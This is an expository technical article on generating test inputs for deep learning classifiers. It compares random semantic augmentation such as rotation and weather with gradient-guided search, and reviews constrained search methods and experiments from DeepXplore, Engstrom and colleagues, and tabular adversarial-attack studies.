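# Data augmentation as a source of test inputs for deep learning models, and why semantic transformations are hard to guide by gradients

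## How augmented data and gradient search each produce test inputs

Data augmentation means making new examples for a machine learning model by altering existing ones in ways meant to keep the correct answer known. Developers mostly use it to enlarge a model's training set. A tester can also run a trained model on the altered examples and look for mistakes.

Most of these models are deep learning models, which pass an input through many layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the weights on the connections between these units until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so a tester cannot read them like ordinary program code and has to judge the model by its outputs on particular inputs.

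An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. If it correctly classifies a photograph of a car, a tester can rotate the photograph by a random angle, such as 17 degrees, and run the classifier again. If the answer is now "boat", the tester has found a mistake that a tilted camera could also cause. The tester can instead leave the car upright and use the gradient of the classifier's error to adjust each pixel's colour values slightly in the direction that increases the error. These adjustments may also change the answer from "car" to "boat", and they are often too small to see.

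Data augmentation and gradient search both start from a seed input, an existing and usually labelled example, but they differ in how they change it. Augmentation applies a semantic transformation, a change that can be described in terms of the scene or the meaning, such as rotating the image, adding fog or replacing one object with another. It picks details such as the angle of rotation at random. Gradient search uses the model's derivatives to choose pixel changes, and hardly anything that happens in front of a camera would produce such changes.

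### Why testers alter data at all

Developers usually test an image classifier by splitting a collection of labelled photographs at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other, the held-out test set. This gives a reasonable estimate of accuracy on more photographs of the same kind. But a condition that is rare in the collection will be about as rare in the test set, and a condition that nobody photographed will be missing from both parts. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, notes that test data usually fail to represent future data fully. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Ordinary testing would rarely reveal this error, because few photographs show such faces. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), a paper on testing self-driving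 cars, gives more serious examples of rare conditions, a crash in the rain and a fatal crash in which the camera missed a white truck against a bright sky.

A test set with too few examples of some conditions can also lead a buyer to choose the wrong model. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) compared two models that detect whether a trail-camera picture contains an animal. One was trained only on day pictures, the other on day and night pictures. On a test set of 864 day and 100 night pictures, the day-only model scored slightly higher, with an F1 of about 0.70 against 0.69 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed animals and false alarms). On real night pictures alone, it scored below 0.1, while the day-and-night model scored about 0.45. Hashemi and colleagues then used a generative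 model to turn day pictures into night ones and added these to the test set. The day-and-night model now scored higher, as it also did when they added real night pictures instead. The ranking reversed on a driving data set too, by smaller margins. These results, from two data sets with two models each, show that such misrankings happen, but not how often. The generative model also had to learn from real night pictures, and a tester who is short of them may not have enough to train it.

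Developers augment training data for variety. Thousands of altered copies teach the model to ignore changes that should not matter, and one implausible copy among them does little harm. In testing, however, developers look for failures, and each copy the model fails on leads to a claim that the model is wrong. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) compares augmenting only the training data, augmenting only the test data, and using no augmentation. Hashemi and colleagues found that pictures made with hand-written prompts worked very poorly for their testing, although retraining requires much less realism.

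They also call the use of synthetic data purely for testing "largely unexplored". That seems too strong, since Tian and colleagues were testing steering networks on artificial rain and fog in 2017, and *DILLEMA* (2025) already used image generators to make test cases. Most of the augmentation literature does concern training, however. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found that earlier surveys looked at accuracy gains from training, so they gathered 50 techniques from 56 papers and tried them as tests on two models that retrieve pictures similar to a query. Several techniques that mix parts of different pictures, including RICAP and MixGen, exposed comparatively few failures, while simulated weather exposed many and still looked fairly realistic. De Silva and colleagues tried each technique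 at only one strength, so the ranking could change with milder or harsher settings. Their criterion for a useful test is more likely to hold up. It requires a change strong enough to expose a weakness that still leaves the picture in its original category.

### Deciding that an answer is wrong

A test needs a test oracle, a rule that decides whether the model's answer is wrong. A new picture has no label yet, and having people label every altered copy would undo most of the labor saved by generating the copies. Testers therefore rely on three substitutes for human labels.

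The simplest way to determine the correct output for a transformed input is to reuse the seed's label. If the original photograph shows a car, so does the rotated one, and any other answer from the model counts as a failure. This method requires a labelled seed and a transformation that preserves the label.

A metamorphic relation is a stated relation between the answers on an input and on its transformed copy. The idea comes from ordinary software testing. For example, a program that computes sines must give the same result for *x* and for π − *x*, and a tester can check this without knowing either value. Likewise, a classifier should give a photograph and its mirror image the same class, even if nobody knows which class is right. However, a model that makes the same mistake on both pictures passes the test. If the output is a number, the relation needs a tolerance. For steering angles,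 Tian and colleagues allow the squared error on a transformed image to reach λ times the mean squared error on the original images. Lowering λ catches more real errors but raises more false alarms. Their rule compares the answer with a human label, so it is close to reusing the original image's label for the transformed copy. Researchers use the word "metamorphic" rather loosely.

DeepXplore uses disagreement between models in place of a known correct answer. Pei and colleagues give the same input to several models trained for the same task, and if one answers "car" and another "face", at least one must be wrong. The tester needs no label, and the transformation may change the correct answer as long as the new picture still has one. But the tester does not learn which model is wrong, and the method misses mistakes that all the models share. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (Ben Braiek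 and Khomh, 2018) describes both this method and metamorphic testing as pseudo-oracles, which are substitutes for an unavailable reference answer.

Any of these rules can fail when the transformation is too large. Tian and colleagues note that a 30-degree rotation may change the correct steering angle, so a different answer from the model is not clear evidence of a fault.

### What the gradient adds

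Training and gradient search use the same calculus on different variables. In training, the examples stay fixed and the weights move. The input gradient is the derivative of the model's loss with respect to each input value, with the weights held fixed, where the loss is a number that grows as the output departs from the correct answer. Write *x* for the photograph as a list of pixel values, *y* for its label, θ for the weights and *L* for the loss. One step of gradient ascent is then

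x′ = x + s · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

where ∇ₓL is the input gradient and *s* is a small step size. The gradient has exactly as many entries as the photograph. If a pixel value is 120, its entry is 0.5 and *s* is 2, the new value is 121; a neighbour with an entry of −1 goes down by 2. The tester computes a fresh gradient at the new picture and repeats until the answer changes or the effort runs out.

The loss is only one possible target. Pei and colleagues climb an objective that raises some models' confidence in "car" while lowering another's, and they add a term for neuron coverage. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that a set of tests drives above a chosen threshold:

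neuron coverage = (units above the threshold on at least one test) / (all units)

If a picture of a car activates five of a network's eight units, the coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%. The measure is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. But high coverage is weak evidence of thorough testing. Ben Braiek and Khomh report that Sun and colleagues reached close to 100% coverage of a digit classifier with 25 randomly chosen images of handwritten digits.

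A gradient provides a lot of information for little computation. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. A tester who wanted to find out by trial how each value affects the loss would have to change one at a time and run the model 150,528 times. A backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers to the input, reusing intermediate results, and gives all 150,528 derivatives with roughly the computation of a few ordinary runs. A tester who tries a random rotation of 17 degrees, by contrast, learns only the model's answer at that angle. The result doesn't show which way to turn the image to find a worse angle, or how the model would respond to fog.

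A small step of length *r* along the gradient raises the loss by about *r* times the length of the gradient. A step of the same length in a random direction changes the loss, up or down, by only about 1/√*d* of that amount, where *d* is the number of input values. For the photograph above, √*d* is about 388. This fits the opening observation of *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) that classifiers are vulnerable to worst-case changes but relatively robust to random noise. De Silva and colleagues found something similar in the retrieval models. Across their techniques, how far an alteration moved a picture in the model's internal representation had almost no rank correlation with the number of failures (−0.03), and they concluded that the direction of the move matters as well as its size.

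The factor of 388 comes from a calculation about pixels, so it doesn't measure how much a gradient would help in choosing a rotation angle. The angle is a rotation's only parameter, and a few dozen random draws already cover its range fairly well.

### The gap, and two ways of measuring accuracy

Random semantic changes can be realistic, but they aren't aimed at the model's weak points. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes many techniques for testing language models as still dependent on random or weakly guided changes, with limited guarantees that the meaning is preserved. Gradients can guide the search towards weak points, but the resulting pixel patterns rarely correspond to real events. Testers usually keep gradient changes tiny, because someone would have to check by eye that a visibly altered picture of a car still shows a car. Testers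 would like a gradient with respect to the camera angle or the density of the fog.

How much this would be worth depends on which accuracy the tester cares about. Suppose there are *n* seeds and *k* transformations, and write 1[correct] for 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it does not:

average accuracy = (1/nk) · Σ over seeds · Σ over transformations · 1[correct]

worst-case accuracy = (1/n) · Σ over seeds · (minimum over transformations) · 1[correct]

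Worst-case accuracy is the share of seeds that the model answers correctly under every transformation tried. If a model fails on each of 100 photographs at exactly one of ten rotations, its average accuracy is 90% and its worst-case accuracy is zero. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) reports an average over a suite of tests, which is a suitable measure of how a model will do under ordinary variation. Random draws estimate that average well. They are less suited to the worst case, because a failure may occupy a narrow range of angles that no draw hit. As more transformations are tried, the measured worst-case accuracy can only fall or stay the same. Trying every combination soon requires many tests. *TestifAI* counts 216 combinations for three transformations at six strengths each, and 916 if the order of application matters.

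Mathematical analysis can help determine whether guidance finds these failures more efficiently by proving what a search will do under stated assumptions. The bounds of Fawzi and colleagues, for example, depend on the curvature of the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the classifier switches from one class to another, so applying them to a given network requires finding out how curved its boundary is. A controlled comparison gives the most direct evidence of the effect of guidance, because it holds the model, the seeds and the number of trials fixed and varies only the search method. Tool evaluations are harder to interpret. The thousands of wrong answers that Pei and colleagues report show that their tool can find failures, but the result depends on the seeds, the constraints and the oracle as well as on the gradient. None of these methods establishes that an image on which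 a model failed still matches its label. People have to look at the images to check that, which is slow. De Silva and colleagues had human raters judge a sample of 900.

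## Mathematical analysis of which input constraints a gradient search can handle

A tester who uses gradients to look for failures is solving a maximisation problem with constraints. The tester chooses an allowed set *S*, which contains all the inputs that they accept as legitimate variants of a seed x₀, and looks for the member of *S* with the highest loss:

find x′ in S that maximises L(θ, x′, y)

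Without *S*, the search could turn a picture of a car into a picture of a boat and then count the answer "boat" as a failure. The choice of *S* also determines how much work the search takes.

### Climbing the loss inside an allowed set

The usual method is projected gradient ascent, which adds a projection to the gradient steps of the previous section. It starts at the seed, or at a random point in *S*. Whenever a step leads outside *S*, the projection replaces the new point by the nearest one inside. With *g* for the input gradient at the current point, one round is

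x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + s · direction(g) )

Here Π is the projection and *s* is the step size. Each round takes little compute if the best direction and the nearest allowed point both have simple formulas, as they do for the limits that testers use most.

Suppose that no pixel may differ from its seed value by more than ε. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … , and each term is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the limit permits. If the tester instead limits the Euclidean distance from the seed (the square root of the summed squared changes), the best change points along the gradient itself:

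limit per pixel: δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), gain ≈ ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + …)

limit on Euclidean distance: δ = ε · g / ‖g‖, gain ≈ ε · ‖g‖

The projections are just as simple. For a per-pixel limit, the program clips each value to the range from x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε. For a Euclidean limit, it scales any change longer than ε down to length ε. For a fixed range of values, such as 0 to 255, it clips each value to that range.

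Suppose an image has three pixels with values from 0 to 1, and the gradient of the loss is (0.4, −0.1, 0.3). If each pixel can change by at most 0.02, the best change is (0.02, −0.02, 0.02), and the first-order gain is 0.02 × (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.016. If all pixels must also change equally, the best change is 0.02 everywhere, and the gain falls to 0.02 × (0.4 − 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.012 because the second pixel must now brighten, which lowers the loss. The limits on pixel values can also reduce the gain. If the third pixel starts at 0.99, it can rise by only 0.01, so the gain when pixels change independently falls from 0.016 to 0.013.

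Requiring every pixel to change by the same amount reduces the gain by a quarter with three pixels, and can remove nearly all of it with many. If the signs of the gradient's entries were random and independent, the entries would mostly cancel in the sum. An equal change would then do about as poorly as the random step in the previous section, with roughly 1/388 of the best gain for a photograph of that size. This figure is only rough, because neighbouring entries of a real gradient are probably not independent, but it helps explain why invisible pixel changes may fool a model while a brightness change usually has to be visible to do so.

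These gains are exact only for a linear model, where one step already gives the worst case. The loss of a deep network curves, and projected gradient ascent can at best promise to end near a stationary point, from which no small allowed move raises the loss to first order. There may be much higher points elsewhere in *S*. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *RobOT*, a framework that generates tests and retrains the model on them, measure how far a test is from being stationary. Their measure is the largest first-order gain still available inside *S*. For a limit per pixel it is

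c(x) = ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + …) − (x − x₀) · g

In the three-pixel example, *c* is 0.016 at the seed and, if the gradient does not change, zero after the best step. For a Euclidean limit, Wang and colleagues give c(x) = ε · ‖g‖, which omits the last term and is correct only at the seed. With a Euclidean limit of 0.02 and the same gradient, their formula still gives 0.0102 after the best step, although no gain remains.

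### DeepXplore's rules for realistic changes

DeepXplore, the tool that looks for disagreements between models, combines this kind of search with changes that might happen to a camera. It takes a seed that all the models put into the same class *c*. It then picks one model *j* at random, and a unit *n* that no test has activated yet, and climbs the joint objective

obj(x) = Σ over k ≠ j of Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

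where Fₖ(x)[c] is model *k*'s confidence in class *c*, fₙ(x) is the output of unit *n*, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the parts. In three runs on handwritten digits Pei and colleagues compared λ₂ = 1 with λ₂ = 0. The coverage term made the pictures differ more from their seeds but reduced the number of disagreements, for example from 871 to 776.

The program alters the gradient before each step, rather than projecting the picture afterwards, so that a step from a legitimate input always ends at another legitimate input. Since the seed is legitimate, all the later pictures are too. Pei and colleagues wrote a separate rule for each kind of change.

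DeepXplore's lighting rule brightens or darkens the whole picture by changing every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient's mean. This direction comes from projecting the gradient onto the vectors whose entries all equal a single number *m*. The nearest such vector minimizes Σ(gᵢ − m)², which is smallest when *m* is the mean. For example, (0.4, −0.1, 0.3) projects to (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so the picture gets brighter. DeepXplore keeps this direction and fixes the step size. A photograph that contains both pure black and pure white cannot change uniformly without leaving the range of pixel values. Clipping the values at 0 and 255 solves this, and the result looks much like an overexposed photograph.

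A second rule imitates an object that blocks part of the lens. The search uses the gradient to change only the pixels inside one small rectangle. For a fixed rectangle, this is also a projection, which sets the gradient entries outside the rectangle to zero. The search cannot choose the rectangle's position by gradient, because the position takes only whole-number values. A rectangle of 50 by 50 pixels fits into a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in 175 × 175 = 30,625 positions. A tester could rank these by adding up the absolute gradient entries inside each rectangle. This needs only one backward pass, but it predicts the effect of small changes, and a rectangle that hides a wheel changes many pixels by 100 or more.

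To simulate dirt on the lens, DeepXplore selects many tiny square patches and only lets them get darker. If the mean gradient in a patch is positive, DeepXplore sets the whole patch's gradient to zero. A patch with a negative mean can still contain positive entries, so the rule as Pei and colleagues state it darkens the patch on average but not necessarily at every pixel. The exact projection would set every positive entry to zero.

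The Android data set describes each app by 545,333 features, each either present (1) or absent (0). DeepXplore changes only the features from the manifest, a file that lists things like the app's permissions. It may add features but never remove them, because removing a permission could break the app, while adding an unused one does no harm. It therefore looks for absent manifest features with a positive gradient and switches them on. In one example, it made three classifiers disagree about a malicious app by adding three manifest entries, including permission to make phone calls. The gradient is used here to rank the candidate features. Its first-order estimate of a feature's effect may be far off, because going from 0 to 1 is the largest change possible.

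Pei and colleagues wrote these rules because most of their constraints "cannot be easily handled by the optimization algorithm". They report that some can be included through Lagrange multipliers, which add a penalty for each violation to the objective. This is one team's experience with the methods of 2017, and they do not say how many constraints they tried. Still, their list shows a pattern in which the easy rules fix which pixels may change and in what proportion, while the hard ones require a choice of place or item.

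The search found many inputs on which the models disagreed. The table gives the number for each of the three models tested per data set, from 2,000 randomly chosen seeds.

| Data | Rule in force | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Lighting | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| General photographs (ImageNet) | Lighting | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Driving scenes | Lighting | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
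| PDF files | Limits on each feature | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Android apps | Add manifest features only | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

All the image counts come from the lighting rule, which has a single parameter, so the gradient only chose between brighter and darker at each step. Pei and colleagues used steps of 10, and if these refer to the usual scale of 0 to 255, about 50 brightness levels cover everything the search could reach. A tester could have tried them all without a gradient. That might have taken more model runs per seed, but the paper doesn't make this comparison. It instead compares DeepXplore's inputs with randomly chosen test images and conventional adversarial inputs (inputs with tiny pixel changes designed to cause errors). DeepXplore's inputs achieved 34.4% and 33.2% more neuron coverage, and retraining digit classifiers on them improved accuracy by an extra 1 to 3%. None of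 the rules rotated a picture or replaced an object. The counts are good evidence that these models disagree when the lighting changes, but they don't show that gradients are a good guide to semantic changes in general.

Search time also depended on the step size. For the ImageNet models, finding a first disagreement took 9.3 seconds with steps of 0.01, about 1 second with steps of 10, and 6.7 seconds with steps of 100. The search was less effective when the models were nearly identical. For a pair of digit classifiers whose training sets differed by 100 of 60,000 examples, it took 616 steps on average. When the sets differed by one example, it found no disagreement in 1,000 steps, which is weak evidence that none exists.

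### Why rotation needs its own parameters

A tester cannot treat rotation like the other constraints and search among the pixels for a rotated picture, because moving a picture even slightly can change its pixel values by far more than the limit allows. In a picture of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide and alternately black (0) and white (255), a shift of one pixel to the right changes every value by 255. That is about 32 times a limit of 8 per pixel, though hardly any viewer would notice the shift. A shift of two pixels, however, restores the original except at the edge. Photographs are smoother, but the pixels along any sharp edge behave in the same way. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) makes the general point that a small rotation or shift can look harmless and yet be a large change by any of the usual pixel measures.

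There is also no simple projection onto the set of shifted or rotated pictures. The average of the striped picture and its shifted copy is plain grey, which is outside the set. To find the rotated picture nearest to a given array of pixels, the tester would have to search through the angles, which is the original problem.

The way out is to search over the transformation parameters. Engstrom and colleagues use three, an angle and two shifts. The pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

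u′ = u · cos φ − v · sin φ + δu

v′ = u · sin φ + v · cos φ + δv

and the tester looks for the φ, δu and δv that maximise the loss. (They write θ for the angle; φ avoids confusion with the model's weights.) The allowed set is now just a range for each number, such as −30 to 30 degrees, and the projection consists of cutting off values outside it.

The search still needs the derivative of the loss with respect to the angle, and the chain rule supplies it. Leave out the shifts for simplicity. A program that rotates a picture goes through the pixels of the new picture and looks up where each one came from. The pixel at (p, q) came from the point

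a = p · cos φ + q · sin φ

b = −p · sin φ + q · cos φ

and differentiating gives da/dφ = b and db/dφ = −a. The point (a, b) usually falls between four pixels of the original. Call their values A (top left), B (top right), C (bottom left) and D (bottom right), and let the point lie a fraction α of the way across and β of the way down. Bilinear interpolation mixes the four values according to their closeness:

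value = (1−α)(1−β)A + α(1−β)B + (1−α)βC + αβD

Its slopes across and down are

H = (1−β)(B−A) + β(D−C)

V = (1−α)(C−A) + α(D−B)

As the angle changes, the new pixel's value therefore changes at the rate b·H − a·V. Multiplying by the input gradient at each pixel and adding up over the picture gives

dL/dφ = Σ over pixels i of gᵢ · (bᵢHᵢ − aᵢVᵢ)

for φ in radians. Standard software carries out this calculation automatically, at little more than the cost of an ordinary input gradient. The same backward pass supplies the derivatives for the two shifts.

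Such a derivative is reliable only for small rotations. Suppose A, B, C and D are 100, 140, 100 and 120, and the point lies in the middle of the four, at a = 20 and b = 50. Then H is 30, V is −10, and the pixel's value changes by 50 × 30 + 20 × 10 = 1,700 per radian, or about 30 per degree. But the point moves almost a whole pixel for each degree of rotation, so after a little over half a degree it lies among a different set of four pixels, with different slopes. The derivative is correct at the current angle but is a poor guide to the pixel's value five degrees further on, and an allowed range of 30 degrees either way contains many such changes of slope.

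Finite differences provide the slope without any calculus. The tester runs the model at two nearby angles and divides:

dL/dφ ≈ [L(φ + h) − L(φ − h)] / 2h

This takes two model runs for each parameter, so six for an angle and two shifts. A one-sided version, which compares the current setting with one nearby setting for each parameter, takes four. Finite differences are therefore practical for a rotation, though impractical for the 150,528 values of a photograph, and they also work when the tester can run the model but can't see inside it. The estimate depends on *h*. If *h* is tiny and the program rounds pixel values to whole numbers, most pixels will not change and the estimate is mostly noise. If *h* is two degrees, the estimate averages over small bumps in the loss. This may help the search get past a poor peak, but it can also hide a failure that spans only one degree.

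Finite differences need few runs, which also weakens the case for using them. Fifty steps at six runs each take 300 runs, and a tester could instead use those runs to try 300 different rotations and shifts.

### Three obstacles that call for different remedies

Guiding semantic transformations by gradients involves three separate difficulties, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. A transformation can easily be described as having "no gradient" when the problem is something else.

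Some transformations and models have no useful derivative. A program that rotates a picture by copying the nearest pixel, without interpolation, produces the same output over a small range of angles and then jumps. The derivative is zero between the jumps and undefined at them. A weather program with internal thresholds has the same problem, as does a model such as a random forest, which combines many yes-or-no splits. The tester can often fix this by rewriting the transformation with interpolation or by using finite differences with a large enough step *h*.

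Other transformations involve a discrete choice, such as which object to replace, which word to use or which permission to add. A search cannot move from a dog to a bicycle in small steps, and interpolating between pixels does not change that. A gradient can still rank the options, as it does for Android features, and researchers have tried to blend discrete options into continuous ones, mostly for text. But the ranking covers only one change at a time. There are about 166 million ways to choose 3 features from 1,000, and the effect of three changes together may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

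Rotation with interpolation has neither of these problems. It has a usable derivative, but following it may lead to the wrong angle. Suppose the search starts at 5 degrees and the loss rises to a small peak at 8 degrees, where the model still answers correctly. The search stops there, and if the model fails only around −22 degrees, the gradient at 5 degrees does not indicate that. More exact derivatives would only take the search to the small peak faster. Restarting from other angles helps, and so does testing many angles directly.

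Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss landscape for rotations and shifts has many spurious peaks, and their gradient search did much worse than trying a grid of settings. In earlier experiments they cite, the peaks for small pixel changes tended to have similar heights, so it matters less which one the search reaches. The mathematics alone would not have predicted this difference, because the loss of a deep network is not concave (shaped like a single hill) in either case, and projected gradient ascent has the same weak guarantee in both. The number of dimensions probably contributes, though this explanation is plausible rather than proven. A search over one angle stops wherever a single slope is zero, whereas a search over 150,528 pixel values can usually find some direction that still goes up.

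### Rules that link several features

The rules so far treat pixels or features separately, or move them all together. Records in a table are harder, because some values follow from others. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give an example from loan applications. The monthly instalment *I* depends on the loan amount *A*, the interest rate *R* and the number of months *T*:

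I = A · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, the instalment is 332.14. If a gradient step raises the loan to 10,100, it must also raise the instalment to 335.46, or the record describes an impossible loan. Clipping each value to its own limits cannot ensure that the two values stay consistent. Malware data have similar constraints. In one of the data sets, the number of imported functions marked as present cannot exceed the recorded total of imports, so a search that only adds features can still produce an invalid record.

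Simonetto and colleagues turned each rule into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds and grows with the violation. For "a is at most b" the penalty is max(0, a − b), and for "a equals b" it is |a − b|. Their search maximizes the loss minus the sum of the penalties, and a repair step corrects violations of the rules that the search cannot handle this way. They tested it on 4,000 loan applications, seeking altered versions that would change a neural network's verdict from rejection to acceptance. Plain projected gradient ascent changed the verdict in 22.2% of cases, but none of the altered applications was valid. When they used a mathematical solver to make these applications valid, none still changed the verdict. The search with penalties found valid applications that changed the verdict in 9.85% of cases. An evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates, mixes and mutates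 them at random and retains the best, did so in 97.48%.

Part of the earlier failure came from how the gradient search took its steps. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) keeps the penalties but changes the rest of the search. The new version shortens its steps when progress stalls, carries over some momentum from the previous step, starts a second time from a random point, and repairs the record after every step. On one of five loan models, the older search left accuracy at 68.3%, while the new one reduced it to 0.2%. Since the model and the data were the same, the earlier failure on that model can't have been due to gradients as such.

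The repair recomputes any feature that a rule defines outright, such as the instalment. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), an earlier version of the same work, explains that the repair leaves other links alone because fixing one might break another in a cycle. The repair also rounds whole-number features towards their seed values, so that rounding never takes them past a limit. For instance, if the search has raised a count from 3 to 4.6, the repaired count is 4.

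Even the improved gradient search failed on network traffic data, where the task was to detect computers controlled by attackers. The data have 360 linked rules, and the search left the accuracy of all five models unchanged, even with more gradient steps. Evolutionary search lowered the accuracy of three of the five, in one case from 96.1% to zero. On hospital data, the gradient search did better than the evolutionary one on all five models. It was also far quicker, taking 1 to 9 seconds across all the data sets, compared with 48 to 165 seconds for evolutionary search. Simonetto and colleagues therefore run the gradient search first and use evolutionary search only on the seeds where the gradient search fails. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same combination to large pretrained models for tables. Trying gradients first seems sensible when nobody knows in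 advance whether they will help, because the attempt takes little time.

*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) lists FENCE among the methods that cover the most kinds of constraint. FENCE groups features into families and accounts for their dependencies whenever it changes a feature. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts the rules from the data, so the tester does not have to write them. Each rule is a list of conditions that cannot all hold together. For example, a web page cannot have 100% empty links and 20% links to other sites. CaFA first runs a gradient search that respects each feature's type and range, then uses a solver to move the result to a nearby record that satisfies the extracted rules. This order had failed completely on the loan data, but CaFA made it work with a gradient step designed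 for mixed types of features and a solver stage that tries to preserve the model's wrong answer. With an older way of extracting rules, its search produced valid failures in 87.6% of cases, compared with at most 60% in earlier work. Extracted rules can be wrong, however, because a combination that never occurs in the data may only be rare, and forbidding it excludes the kind of case that testing is supposed to find.

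Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, returned to the Lagrange multipliers that DeepXplore's developers had mostly given up on. For each rule of the form g(x) ≤ b, their objective contains the terms

λ · v + (ρ/2) · v², where v = g(x) − b

The search minimizes these terms together with the size of the change. After each step it replaces the multiplier λ by λ + ρ · v, so the penalty for a rule that remains broken keeps growing. When the rule holds by a margin, the multiplier falls back towards zero. The squared term pulls the search towards valid records from the start, while λ is still small. This method requires every rule to be differentiable, as the loan formula is, so it cannot handle the position of a rectangle.

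Nishad and colleagues' results on the loan data depended on the budget. With 300 rounds for each method and a small population for the evolutionary search, the multiplier method found valid failures for 45.2% of the seeds and the evolutionary search for 19.4%. With 625 rounds and a population ten times as large, the evolutionary search did better, at 69.4% against 56.6%. However, each of its rounds then took about six times as long, so the two methods used far from equal computing time. On four other data sets, the methods came within about 1 percentage point of each other at the larger budget. Two of these data sets came from water plants and had no known rules, so the researchers used only linear rules learned from normal sensor readings, and a record that satisfies these may still be physically impossible.

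Satisfying the links also doesn't establish whether the model's answer is wrong. A loan application with a higher income and a consistent instalment is possible, but perhaps the bank should now accept it. Like the studies of pixels, the studies of tabular data rely on a limit on the total change to keep the original label valid. This is fairly safe for pixels, because people can't see the difference, but a small change in income may justify a different decision on a borderline loan.

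### Costs and guarantees by type of constraint

The guarantees in the table concern the constraint and the search, and don't ensure that the seed's label still applies. "Local" means that the method follows the slope of the loss at the current point and may miss higher losses elsewhere.

| Constraint | Work for one step | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per pixel, Euclidean limit or range of values | One backward pass, then cutting off or shrinking | Constraint always holds; search is local |
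| Equal change of brightness | One backward pass and an average | Changes stay equal until values reach the end of the range; search is local, but trying all levels is feasible |
| Rectangle at a fixed position | One backward pass; entries outside set to zero | Constraint always holds; search is local |
| Position of a rectangle | One backward pass to rank positions, or one model run per position | Best position only if the tester tries them all |
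| Binary features that may only be added | One backward pass to rank features | Nothing is removed; ranking may be wrong for a full change from 0 to 1 |
| Rotation and shift, with interpolation | One backward pass, or four to six model runs | Parameters stay in range; search is local and may stop at a poor peak |
| Feature defined by a formula | One backward pass, then recomputing the feature | Formula holds after repair, but the repair may undo the wrong answer |
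| Other differentiable links | One backward pass with penalties or multipliers | None during the search; the tester must check the final record |
| Logical rules given to a solver | A solver run after the gradient search | Rules hold if the solver finds a record, but the wrong answer may disappear |

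## Controlled experiments on rotation and translation

Interpolated rotation has a usable derivative, so only an experiment can show whether following it leads to failures. Engstrom and colleagues ran such an experiment in a paper posted in 2017 and revised in 2019. They compared three search methods on the same classifiers and test images, with the same allowed range of angles and shifts, so the methods differed only in how they chose an angle and a shift.

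### Gradient steps, ten random draws and a grid

The pictures came from three data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes, resized to 299 by 299 pixels). Each search could rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. Black pixels filled the areas left empty.

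The grid search tried every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, a total of 775 settings per picture. The random search (worst-of-k with k = 10) drew ten settings and kept the one on which the model did worst. The gradient search started from a random setting and took 200 steps of projected gradient ascent, each 1% of a parameter's range. The table gives the accuracy (%) of classifiers with standard training, including at a single random setting.

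| Data set | Unaltered | One random setting | Gradient search | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| ImageNet | 75.96 | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |

Every failure a search finds is real, but it may miss others, so the lowest figure in each row is the closest to the true worst-case accuracy. The gradient search lowered accuracy by only between a quarter and a third as much as the grid search did. Ten random draws lowered it more than 200 gradient steps did on all three data sets. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient search lowered accuracy no more than a single random setting did.

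Rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more together than separately. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66.17% under a grid search over shifts alone, 24.71% over angles alone, and 2.80% over both. A tester who checks one transformation at a time would miss many of these failures.

Rotating a picture in software leaves black corners and can cut off part of the object, which tilting a camera doesn't do, so some of the failures might come from these side effects. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by placing each picture on a larger black canvas, so nothing was cut off, and training new models on these pictures. The grid still reduced accuracy from 91.81% to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 15.38% on ImageNet. They also filled the empty areas with a mirror image of the picture's edge, and the standard CIFAR-10 model did just as badly. But the filling mattered for models trained on rotated pictures.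 One trained with black filling scored 59.87% on the grid with black filling and 40.55% with mirrored filling. A tester should try more than one kind of filling before attributing failures to the rotation itself.

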